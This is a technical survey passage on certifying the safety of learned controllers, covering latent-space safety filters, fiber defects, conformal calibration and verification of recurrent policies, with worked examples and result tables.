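The certificates described so far start from a formula for the unsafe states, such as a distance of zero or less, but many failures have no such formula. For example, a robot that pulls an open bag of sweets up by its bottom will spill them. People can recognize the spill in a photograph but cannot write it as an inequality in positions and joint angles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore defines safety on the latent state of a world model, where a classifier can learn it from labelled images. Other researchers use latent states to save computation, since a barrier function of three variables is easier to find and check than one of six. In both cases the analysis concerns the latent state, or code for short, and whether the result also holds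 for the physical system is a separate question.

### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter uses three learned parts. An encoder turns observations into a code $z$, a transition model predicts the next code $z'$ after an action $a$, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ returns a positive number for safe codes and a negative one for failures. Checking $\ell$ alone would be too late, because a spill can become unavoidable before the first sweet leaves the bag. The filter therefore uses a value function that satisfies

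$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

$V(z)$ is the lowest score the system will reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on. In the braking example with $\ell = d$, a car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s has a score of 10 but a $V$ of about −16, because it needs about 26 metres to stop.

While $V$ is positive, the task policy controls the robot. Otherwise the filter switches to the action with the highest value. The filter learns $V$ from rollouts of the world model, which requires no real spills beyond those in the training data.

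In one of the simulated tasks the code has 544 entries, far too many for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning. Their monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 (the score combines missed failures and false alarms, and 1 is best), and the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. They acknowledge that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to constraints that change at run time. It defines the failure set by similarity in the latent space and calibrates a threshold that sets its size.

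A latent barrier is an alternative to the value function. It is an ordinary barrier function, but it takes the code as its input.

### Errors in the latent model

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out when a latent barrier protects the physical system. In this literature, positive barrier values are safe, the reverse of the convention used for the braking car. Let $\varphi(z)$ be the barrier, and suppose that under the latent model the policy keeps the rate of change of $\varphi$ at or above $-\alpha\varphi$ for some constant $\alpha > 0$. A positive $\varphi$ can then decrease, but its maximum rate of decrease shrinks as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

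The real code may move differently from the model's prediction. There are two ways to get from a physical state to the next code: let the system move and encode the result, or encode the state first and let the latent model predict. The latent-model error $\eta$ is the largest difference between the two over all states considered. (In continuous time, it compares the two velocities of the code.) If $\varphi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

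$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \;\ge\; -\alpha\varphi - L\eta.$$

At $\varphi = -L\eta/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so the barrier cannot fall any further. The error therefore requires a safety margin of $\sigma = L\eta/\alpha$.

In an example with two vehicles, the physical state has six variables, which give each vehicle's position and heading. The latent code has only three, which give the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The vehicles must stay 4.5 units apart, and the latent model omits a disturbance of up to 1 unit per second. With $\alpha = 2$ and $L = 1$, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier must enforce a distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its target and kept the required distance.

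The designers chose this code by hand, and it contains everything that safety depends on. A learned code, by contrast, may map safe and unsafe states to the same point. Lutkus and colleagues therefore count a point as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. This rule is sound, but a single unsafe state rules out every safe state that maps to the same point. It also doesn't measure how much safety varies among the states that map to one point.

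Their second example uses a learned encoder to compress the four state variables of a cart-pole system to two. The theory guarantees that the encoded state approaches a region around its resting point, but the physical state may still be far from rest because many physical states have nearly the same encoding. Lutkus and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions on a grid of points and note that this check is not a rigorous verification. They leave control from images to future work.

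### States that share a code

A fiber is the set of all physical states with the same code. Suppose an encoder keeps only the braking car's distance. Two cars that are both 20 metres away, one moving at 5 m/s and the other at 25 m/s, lie on the same fiber. Under full braking, the slower car stops with about 18 metres to spare, while the faster one needs about 21 metres more than it has. A barrier that depends only on the code gives both cars the same value.

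Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this variation. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of a physical state $x$, with negative values for unsafe states. For each code $z$, choose one reachable state $x_z$ as a reference. The fiber defect is the largest drop in true safety from the reference to any other reachable state on the fiber:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x \text{ with code } z} \big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big).$$

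States safer than the reference do not count toward the defect, which is zero if all states on the fiber are equally safe. For the two cars, with the slower one as the reference, the defect would be about 39 metres.

The transfer bound needs one more condition, calibration: the barrier must not overstate the safety of the reference state, so $\varphi(z) \le h(x_z)$. For any reachable state $x$ with code $z$, the definition of the defect and the calibration then give

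$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_z) - D(z) \;\ge\; \varphi(z) - D(z).$$

True safety is at least the barrier's value minus the defect. If the barrier starts above $-\sigma$, it never falls below that level, so true safety never falls below $-(\sigma + \bar D)$, where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber.

This floor is negative, so the bound limits how unsafe the system can become but does not prove it safe. To guarantee safety, a designer must subtract $\sigma + \bar D$ from the barrier and prove the barrier condition again for the shifted function. The second proof can fail because the policy must now keep the system out of a larger region.

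### A failure that no monitor can detect

Mootz and colleagues use a system with two variables to show that the defect can be infinite even when the latent model is perfect:

$$\dot x_1 = u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - a\,x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2.$$

The encoder keeps only $x_1$, the latent model is $\dot z = u$, where the dot denotes a rate of change, and the barrier is $\varphi = 1 - z$. The latent model is exact because $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$.

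Let $a = -1$, which makes the hidden variable unstable, and let both $x_1$ and the action $u$ be zero throughout. If $x_2$ also starts at zero, nothing changes and true safety stays at 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, it grows as $0.1e^t$. True safety is then $1 - 0.05e^t$, which becomes negative after about three units of time and keeps falling without limit. In both runs, the code is always 0 and the barrier is always 1.

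Any monitor that receives only codes and actions must therefore give the same output in both runs. Remembering past codes does not help, nor does comparing the latent model's predictions with what happened, since the predictions are exact. Any other barrier on this code would also fail, because its value would have to be below every true safety value on the fiber. Only an encoder that keeps more information would fix the problem.

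This impossibility result depends on three properties of the hidden variable.

- It leaves no trace in the code. If $\dot x_1$ were $u + c\,x_2$, a monitor could calculate $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$, although a small $c$ would greatly amplify any noise.
- It is unstable.
- It can lower true safety without limit. If $h$ contained $0.5\tanh(x_2)$ instead of $0.5\,x_2$, the hidden variable could lower safety by at most 0.5, and $\varphi = 0.5 - z$ would be a valid certificate.

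With a positive $a$, the hidden variable $x_2$ is stable and settles at $x_1/a$. Suppose $x_1$ stays at 0.5 and $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier is then 0.5 for any $a$. With $a = 0.8$, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8. Relative to a reference state with $x_2 = 0$, the defect is $0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$, so the guaranteed floor is 0.1. The bound is tight because a run that starts at $x_2 = 0.8$ has a true safety of exactly 0.1. The floor falls as $a$ falls.

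| $a$ | Barrier | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Defect | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | none | infinite | none |

Control theorists call a linear system detectable if every part of its state that the output does not reveal dies out by itself. Safety requires less, because a hidden part may persist or grow as long as $h$ does not depend on it. Mootz and colleagues prove that, for linear systems under some boundedness conditions, if this weaker requirement holds, every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin, and otherwise no continuous barrier does. The theorem excludes borderline cases in which a hidden part neither grows nor decays. Engineers can check the requirement with linear algebra before training a policy or a barrier.

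For nonlinear systems there is only a sufficient condition for a finite defect. If the hidden variables contract at a rate of at least $a$ and the rest of the system drives them by at most $\kappa$, they stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero, where $V_0$ bounds their starting values. The resulting bound on the defect can be loose. In the example with $a = 0.8$, the bound is 1.425, more than three times the true value and far more than the barrier's 0.5 could absorb.

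### Model error and fiber defect in learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues tested which of the two margins matters in practice by training encoders that compress the four state variables of a cart and pole into a two-variable code. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict how the code changes over time and to imitate an expert controller. Another 30 were also trained on a third objective, called a safety readout, which required a linear function of the code to give the cart's position.

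Both kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well. The researchers excluded one plain encoder from the comparison because it let the cart leave the track. For the rest, they estimated both margins and checked whether the barrier's largest value exceeded their sum. If it does, the transfer bound would guarantee safety in a non-empty region of codes.

| | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
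|---|---|---|
| Latent-model error, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Non-empty region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The estimated defects of the two groups did not overlap, whereas the model errors did and were somewhat larger on average for the better group. True safety is at most 1 in this problem, so a defect of 0.8 plus the model-error margin, about 0.2 on average for the plain encoders, uses up almost all of it. The result for the readout encoders also depends on the barrier's rate $\alpha$, because the model-error margin is proportional to $1/\alpha$. The table uses $\alpha = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$, only three of the 30 readout encoders had a non-empty region, while the plain encoders had none at any rate tested.

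All 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares only what the bound can guarantee. It does not certify any of the controllers, because Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from sampled states, which can miss the worst case, and did not build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier. Their encoders received the physical state as input and were trained on true states and their derivatives, which are not available to a world model that learns from images. Extending the analysis to encoders with memory is an open problem.

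### When the observation lacks the information

A better encoder cannot recover information that the sensors did not record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates two versions of this problem on a robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observation does not show whether the system is safe now. In a prediction gap, the observation shows a failure once it has happened but gives no warning beforehand.

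To test the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter using both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter using only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of them. Colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, and infrared images removed 80%. A classifier using the colour images was still 87% accurate, mainly because most frames were safe. When safe and unsafe frames were weighted equally, its accuracy was only 63%.

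Training the world model to reconstruct the infrared image as well, while still giving it only colour images, removed most of the problem. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened at widely varying temperatures and often too early, because the code contained no more information about the current temperature than before. The training probably helped the model predict that lifting the pan lowers the risk.

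In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With colour images alone, the world model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a tactile sensor on the finger as well, it made this error only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter's threshold instead of changing this world model.

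### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns any risk score into a filter that accepts unsafe actions at a rate of at most $\delta$. It computes the risk scores of $n$ unsafe actions not used in training and sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. The filter accepts only actions that score below this threshold.

The proof is a counting argument. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it lies below the threshold is at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta$. With 50 recorded spills and $\delta = 0.12$, $k$ is 6 and the bound is 6/51, or 11.8%.

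The bound holds even if the score comes from a poor classifier, but the filter then rejects more safe actions. Kim and colleagues calibrated both rice filters for a miss rate of 12%. With a full bottle, rice spilled in 14% of 50 trials with each filter. With an empty bottle, the filter with the tactile sensor allowed 60% of the pouring movements, while the filter that used only colour images allowed 18%.

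The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the recorded and new cases carries no information. A planner can violate this by choosing actions unlike those in the recordings. The bound holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, so the miss rate can exceed it for an unlucky calibration set.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the prediction errors of a latent model. The latent code consists of a few numbers computed from the image and their changes since the last frame, and it has 10 to 24 entries in the tasks with safety constraints. A network predicts the shape of an ellipsoid around each predicted code, and calibration on held-out transitions sets its size. Each ellipsoid may miss the true code with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the total failure probability over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. With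 15 steps and $\delta = 0.15$, each step may fail 1% of the time, which requires at least 99 calibration transitions.

The controller carries these ellipsoids along the planned trajectory to form a tube that contains the true codes with probability at least $1-\delta$. It keeps the whole tube close to the training data and inside the region that a separately calibrated classifier labels safe. The experiments used 35 runs per task. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, the method was safe in every run, and a latent reachability filter was safe in 37%. When an arm had to keep a cube low, the method was safe in 94% of runs and the filter in none. On a third task, which limited a joint's angle, both methods were safe in every run.

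The theorem covers only the tube of latent codes, so physical safety also depends on the classifier. The theorem assumes that errors under the controller are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which came from randomized runs. The proof also treats deviations from the plan as linear and has no separate term for the resulting error.

### How many safe actions a filter rejects

Two filters with the same bound on missed failures can differ greatly in how many safe transitions they reject. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, estimate how much of this difference comes from the encoder. They divide codes and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe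 transitions to avoid accepting any recorded failure. Unlike the fiber defect, the overlap can be computed using only recorded transitions with safety labels.

The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past walls and a block. The block's position appears only in the camera image. The first filter uses the latent code of a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. The researchers calibrated all three filters to miss 2% of unsafe actions.

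| | World model's code | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

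The rows on accepted actions show that a conformal bound can hold overall without holding for each type of unsafe action. The first filter meets the 2% bound overall but accepts 15% of the actions that are unsafe because of the block. The camera image contains the block, but the world model's encoder discards it. In a test on 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed within each pair, and this made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86%. These results come from a single environment, and the calibration used random actions, so the 2% bound does not formally cover the actions a planner proposes.

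### Discrete latent models

If the latent model has finitely many states, a model checker can calculate the probability of failure directly. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) compress each physical state into a string of bits and learn a Markov decision process on these strings. They also train a new policy on the strings to imitate the original one. They reserve some bits for labels such as "unsafe", so a state that has failed never shares a string with one that has not, but two states with the same string can still have different futures.

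The theory measures this difference with a bisimulation distance. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and, for every action, the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The distance extends this to states that behave almost alike. Let $L_R$ be the average error in the predicted reward and $L_P$ the average distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next code. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the average distance between a physical state and its code is then at most

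$$\frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Both errors can be estimated from samples with a stated confidence. The guarantee holds only for the new policy, and it assumes that the environment keeps returning to the same set of states, as it does when every episode ends in a reset. A second bound covers any two states with the same code, and it loosens as the policy visits them less often.

Delgrange and colleagues tested five standard control tasks with 512 to 16,384 latent states. For CartPole, the latent model gives a discounted failure probability of 0.032. The upper bounds on the errors $L_R$ and $L_P$ are 0.005 and 0.40, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula bounds the difference between the latent and true values by about 40. A discounted probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not restrict the true value. For LunarLander, which has the smallest $L_P$ of the five, the bound is still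 about 15. The latent models may be much more accurate than these bounds guarantee.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use such models to combine policies. They divide a large environment into rooms and train policies in each room to leave safely through a particular exit. These policies work on codes from the start, so they need no separate imitation step. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the latent models to choose an exit for each room.

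A policy's success in a room can depend on where the agent enters, which depends on the planner's earlier choices. The method therefore estimates the entrance probabilities under a random planner so that the rooms' guarantees can be reused. In a grid world with moving obstacles, a standard reinforcement learning method never found a policy that reached the distant target. The combined controller reached it with high probability, and its measured success was close to the latent models' prediction.

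## Policies with memory and guarantees from sampling

A recurrent policy acts on two inputs, the current observation and the hidden state it carries over from the previous step. When a van blocks a self-driving car's camera view of the road, for example, the hidden state determines whether the car brakes. A verifier must therefore account for both the possible observations and the hidden states that can occur with each one.

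### Memories that no history produces

Suppose the car's memory has two units. The first is 1 if the camera last detected an obstacle, and the second is 1 if it last detected a clear road. Every drive then leaves the memory at (1, 0) or (0, 1). The simplest over-approximation is a box, which bounds each unit separately, here between 0 and 1, so it also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the policy would coast at (0, 0), the verifier cannot prove that the car brakes, even though the memory never takes that value.

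*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) calls a hidden state feasible if some history that the policy can experience leads to it. Let $H^*(s)$ be the set of hidden states feasible in state $s$, let $o$ be the observation there, and let $f(h,o)$ be a margin that is positive when the policy avoids the unwanted action. The policy can fail in $s$ exactly when some $h$ in $H^*(s)$ has $f(h,o) \le 0$. The feasible set depends on the state. For example, the memory (0, 1) is feasible behind a van on an empty road, but not if the camera saw an obstacle just before the van pulled in.

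Boxes also get worse over time, as a small network from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, shows. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one memory unit $h$, which starts at 0:

$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

The first inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 2. A box pairs the largest value of the first with the smallest value of the second, so its upper limit for $h$ rises to 1, then 2, then 3 over three steps. But $x_2 - x_1$ is never greater than $x_1 + x_2$, so $h$ stays at 0.

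### Unrolling and invariants

Unrolling avoids boxes by making one copy of the network per time step and connecting each copy's memory to the next. The result is an ordinary network without memory, whose hidden states are exactly those that the admitted inputs produce. The 2019 tool RNSVerify does this for recurrent ReLU policies. It requires access to both the network and a model of the problem, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). The worst-case effort grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does for policies without memory.

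Hosseini and colleagues measured this growth on a lunar lander in uncertain wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the lander's angle stays below a limit at step $t$. They compared RNSVerify with a more compact mixed-integer encoding from 2023 and with their own method, which first propagates bounds through time to identify ReLUs that need no case split. The table gives the range of times for three angle limits.

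| Step | RNSVerify | 2023 encoding | With bounds through time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

At step 10, the newest method is about four times as fast as the 2023 encoding. But its running time still grew five- to eightfold between steps 6 and 10, and the braking benchmark has 238 steps.

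An invariant removes the dependence on the number of steps. It is a set of memories, or of pairs of state and memory, that contains every starting point and that no step can leave. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, bound each memory unit by a formula in $t$. For example, if a unit starts at 0 and computes $h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + x)$ from inputs between −3 and 3, the proposed invariant is that $h$ is at most $3(t-1)$ when step $t$ begins. This holds at $t=1$, and each step adds at most 3, so it continues to hold, and the output cannot exceed 15 within five steps. The verifier checks a single copy of the network, with the memory and $t$ as extra inputs.

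This method is sound, but it requires finding an invariant, and bounding each unit separately still allows combinations of values that the memory can never hold. Jacoby and colleagues tested it on speaker recognition, where it was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling. They let the inputs vary freely within their range, which for a policy would include sequences of observations that the environment never produces.

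Hosseini and colleagues instead search for invariants of the closed loop. The search either starts from the initial states and adds everything reachable until nothing new appears, or starts from all states and memories and applies the system's step until only safe ones remain. They prove that no algorithm can settle every question about an unlimited future for such systems, so the search may end without a result. For a pole-balancing policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, which receives positions but not velocities, the search took about ten seconds to prove that the pole always stays within 4.5 degrees of vertical. The proof assumes that the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright, and it replaces the trigonometric equations of motion with linear pieces. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, two of four queries reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

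### Replacing the memory with a small controller

A finite-state controller has a short list of memory nodes instead of a continuous hidden state. For each node and observation, a table gives the probabilities of the actions and the next node. If the environment has a known finite model with $|S|$ states and the controller has $|N|$ nodes, the two form a Markov chain with at most $|S| \cdot |N|$ states. A model checker can calculate the probability of failure in this chain. It can also compute which pairs of state and node are reachable, which resolves the problem of feasible memories.

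Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract such a controller from a trained recurrent network. They insert a small network that compresses the hidden state to $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which allows up to $3^B$ nodes. They then run the policy and record which nodes occur and the transitions between them. If the controller fails the specification, they examine its decisions in the critical states. If those decisions are nearly random, they take this as a sign that the network needs more training. Otherwise, they allow more nodes.

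A toy example shows why the number of nodes matters. Three states look the same to the agent, which must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller can alternate between up and down and meet the requirement. In the largest experiment, with 160,000 states, a nine-node controller had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. The whole procedure took a little over two hours.

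Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to 520,000 states. One of their extraction methods merges histories after which the network behaves alike. The other trains a second network whose memory can take only a chosen number of values, so its size cannot grow exponentially with $B$. On the largest model, a drone task, the trained network reached its goal in an estimated 61% of simulated runs. The extracted controllers averaged three to five nodes and had a calculated success probability of 58%. An established solver that works directly on the model found a controller with a success probability of only 40% after 30 minutes, about as long as training and extraction took together.

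The 58% guarantee applies to the controller, not the network. The controller imitates the network on sampled runs, and nothing bounds how often they differ elsewhere. A developer who needs the guarantee should therefore deploy the controller. It usually performs almost as well as the network, but not always. Hudák and colleagues also trained policies for whole families of environments, and in one obstacle-avoidance family the performance gap widened as the network improved. When they let the extracted model keep a continuous memory, it matched the network, so the small number of nodes had caused the gap.

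### Learned beliefs

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has observed and done. It is an information state, the ideal kind of memory. Behind the van, the car's belief might be 70% "obstacle ahead" and 30% "empty road". The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each new observation, but the exact update requires a model of the environment and a sum over all its states.

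Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, learn both the model and the update. They build on the discrete latent models of Delgrange and colleagues and train a network to turn the old belief, the action and the new observation into the next belief. The policy then acts on this belief instead of an arbitrary hidden state. Their theorem bounds the average difference between the policy's value in the real environment and in the latent model by

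$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(E_1 + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,E_2\right).$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward in the latent model, $E_1$ combines the reward errors with the belief error, and $E_2$ adds up the errors in transitions, observations and beliefs. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula multiplies $E_2$ by 9,900. If $E_2$ is 0.001, this term allows a difference of about 10, while the value can be at most 100.

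A second theorem states that histories with similar beliefs have similar values, but its error term is divided by the probability of each history. For a history with a probability of one in 1,000, this multiplies the errors by 1,000, so the guarantee is weakest for rare histories. Both theorems also assume that the agent sees the true state during training and that every episode ends in a reset. They concern expected reward, which a rare crash can leave almost unchanged. In experiments, the method was the only one of three that learned to recall a card's suit from eight steps earlier. Avalos and colleagues leave the formal verification of such policies to future work.

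### Sampling feasible memories

The exact share of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard to compute, like the size of a failing region for a network without memory. Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate it. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps:

1. During training, record pairs of the environment's state and the policy's hidden state.
2. Train a classifier on these data to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given state.
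3. For a state of interest, draw random vectors from the whole hidden space and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each accepted vector with the observation for that state, and count how often it chooses the unwanted action.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $N$ independent samples each count as 0 or 1, their average differs from the true mean by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to have

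$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose a developer wants a margin of five percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of its test examples. That leaves two points for the uncertainty about the classifier's error rate and two for the count of violations. Each part may fail with probability 0.0005, so each needs $\ln(4000)/(2 \cdot 0.02^2) \approx 10{,}368$ samples. (Marzari and Marchesini print $\ln(2000)$ in this calculation, which does not match their own division of the error.)

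The experiments tested RNN-ProVe on agents that cross a grid with obstacles and see only the neighbouring cells, and on pairs of agents that must push a box together. The table compares it with uniform sampling without the classifier and with a slow baseline that bounds the network's output over the feasible region. RNN-ProVe and uniform sampling each used a million random vectors. The margins hold at a stated confidence of 99%.

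| Task | Hidden units | RNN-ProVe | Without classifier | Slow baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 23.87% | 1.44% in 223 s |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% | no result in 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | not tested | not applicable |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | not tested | not applicable |

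Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, excluding classifier training. On the smallest grid, sampling without the classifier overstated the violations about 17-fold because it included infeasible memories. The baseline's 1.44% on that grid comes from an exact feasibility test, so its close agreement with RNN-ProVe's estimate supports the learned classifier. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement supports only the sampling. In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate. For the 16×16 grid, the certificate bounds the violation share at 3.4%, and the classifier's error of 1.64% accounts for most of the margin.

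### What the RNN-ProVe bound covers

The theorem behind these margins wrongly compares RNN-ProVe's estimate, which is a share of the accepted vectors, with the share of the whole hidden space that violating memories occupy. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the random vectors, and 13.37% of those led to a violation, so violating vectors made up only about 1.5% of the whole space. The two figures differ by almost 12 percentage points, far more than the stated margin of 1.05. Hoeffding's inequality does support a narrower claim, that the estimate is close to the true share of violations among all vectors the classifier would accept.

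The proof assumes that the classifier's error rate limits how much the share can change between accepted vectors and feasible ones. This assumption fails when feasible memories are rare. Suppose 1% of a million random vectors are feasible, and the classifier accepts all 10,000 of them along with 1% of the rest. It is right 99% of the time, yet 9,900 of the 19,900 accepted vectors are infeasible. The error rate also depends on the test examples. The feasible examples come from training runs, while the classifier later classifies random vectors, and the paper does not explain where the infeasible examples come from.

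A more basic problem in grid worlds is that a random vector is almost never a feasible memory. With finitely many observations and actions, the possible histories are countable, and each leads a fixed network to a single hidden state. The feasible memories therefore have zero total volume, and the accepted vectors can only resemble them. The recorded memories also come from a network whose weights were still changing.

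RNN-ProVe's percentages are thus estimates for memories similar to those seen in training. They are not crash rates, because every accepted vector counts equally, no matter how often the policy would have that memory when deployed. The method may still be useful for finding states in which a policy acts safely or dangerously depending on its memory. For example, a map of the 8×8 grid shows violations concentrated in particular cells near obstacles.

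### Certificates from whole episodes

Running complete episodes avoids the question of feasibility, because the policy produces its own memories, each as often as it would in use. If an episode fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent episodes all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. After $n$ runs without a failure, one can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

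Showing that a policy's failure rate is below one in a million at 99% confidence requires $\ln(100) \cdot 10^6$, or about 4.6 million, runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 trillion because it does not use the fact that no run failed. Hudák and colleagues evaluated each network with 512 simulations. If all 512 succeeded, the failure rate would be below 0.9% at the same confidence.

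The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance. Restarting the count after each failure until a long enough series without failures appears would invalidate the bound. With one failure, the same claim takes about 6.6 million runs in total. The runs must also be a random sample. Some testers use Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new environment to make a failure as likely as possible. This can find failures faster, but the formula does not apply to runs chosen this way, even if none of them fail.

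The bound does not depend on episode length, network size or the kind of memory, although longer episodes take more time to run. For the braking car, 4.6 million episodes of 11.9 seconds amount to 1.7 years of continuous driving, which is impractical on a test track but feasible in a fast simulator. The result would cover the car's images, memory and motion together, without over-approximation.

A guarantee from sampling covers only episodes of the tested length under the tested conditions. As with conformal calibration, future cases must come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a policy always crashes in fog. If fog occurs in 0.1% of test drives, a developer would notice the problem after a few thousand runs. If the test drives contain no fog, even 4.6 million clean runs provide no evidence about how the policy handles it, and the crash rate would be at least 1% in a region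 where 1% of drives are foggy.

Small changes can also compound over a long episode. If new conditions make each possible outcome of a step at most 1% more likely, a particular 238-step episode can become up to $1.01^{238} \approx 10.7$ times as likely. The bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million. For 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000 and the bound rises to 2.1%. A worst-case proof still holds as long as the new conditions stay within the set it covers.

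### Transformers and language-model agents

A transformer policy receives a series of past observations, often with the actions taken, and uses attention to weigh them against each other. This history serves as its memory, in place of a single hidden state updated at every step. A window of 100 frames from the braking car's camera has 102,400 pixels, and a box around them includes absurd sequences, such as one where an obstacle is 30 metres away, then 12, then 25.

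Marzari and colleagues consider verifying transformer policies an open problem. Attention is not piecewise linear, so even a single decision is hard to verify, and existing abstractions poorly capture how the policy uses a history of varying length. The one transformer method in their comparison covers robustness at a single step, and they classify it as not ready for reinforcement learning.

The extraction methods of Hudák and colleagues need only a policy's observations and actions, so they could in principle be applied to a transformer. But the team tested them on recurrent networks, and the guarantee again requires a finite model of the environment. Nobody has a complete model of this kind for a language-model agent that reads web pages and runs programs.

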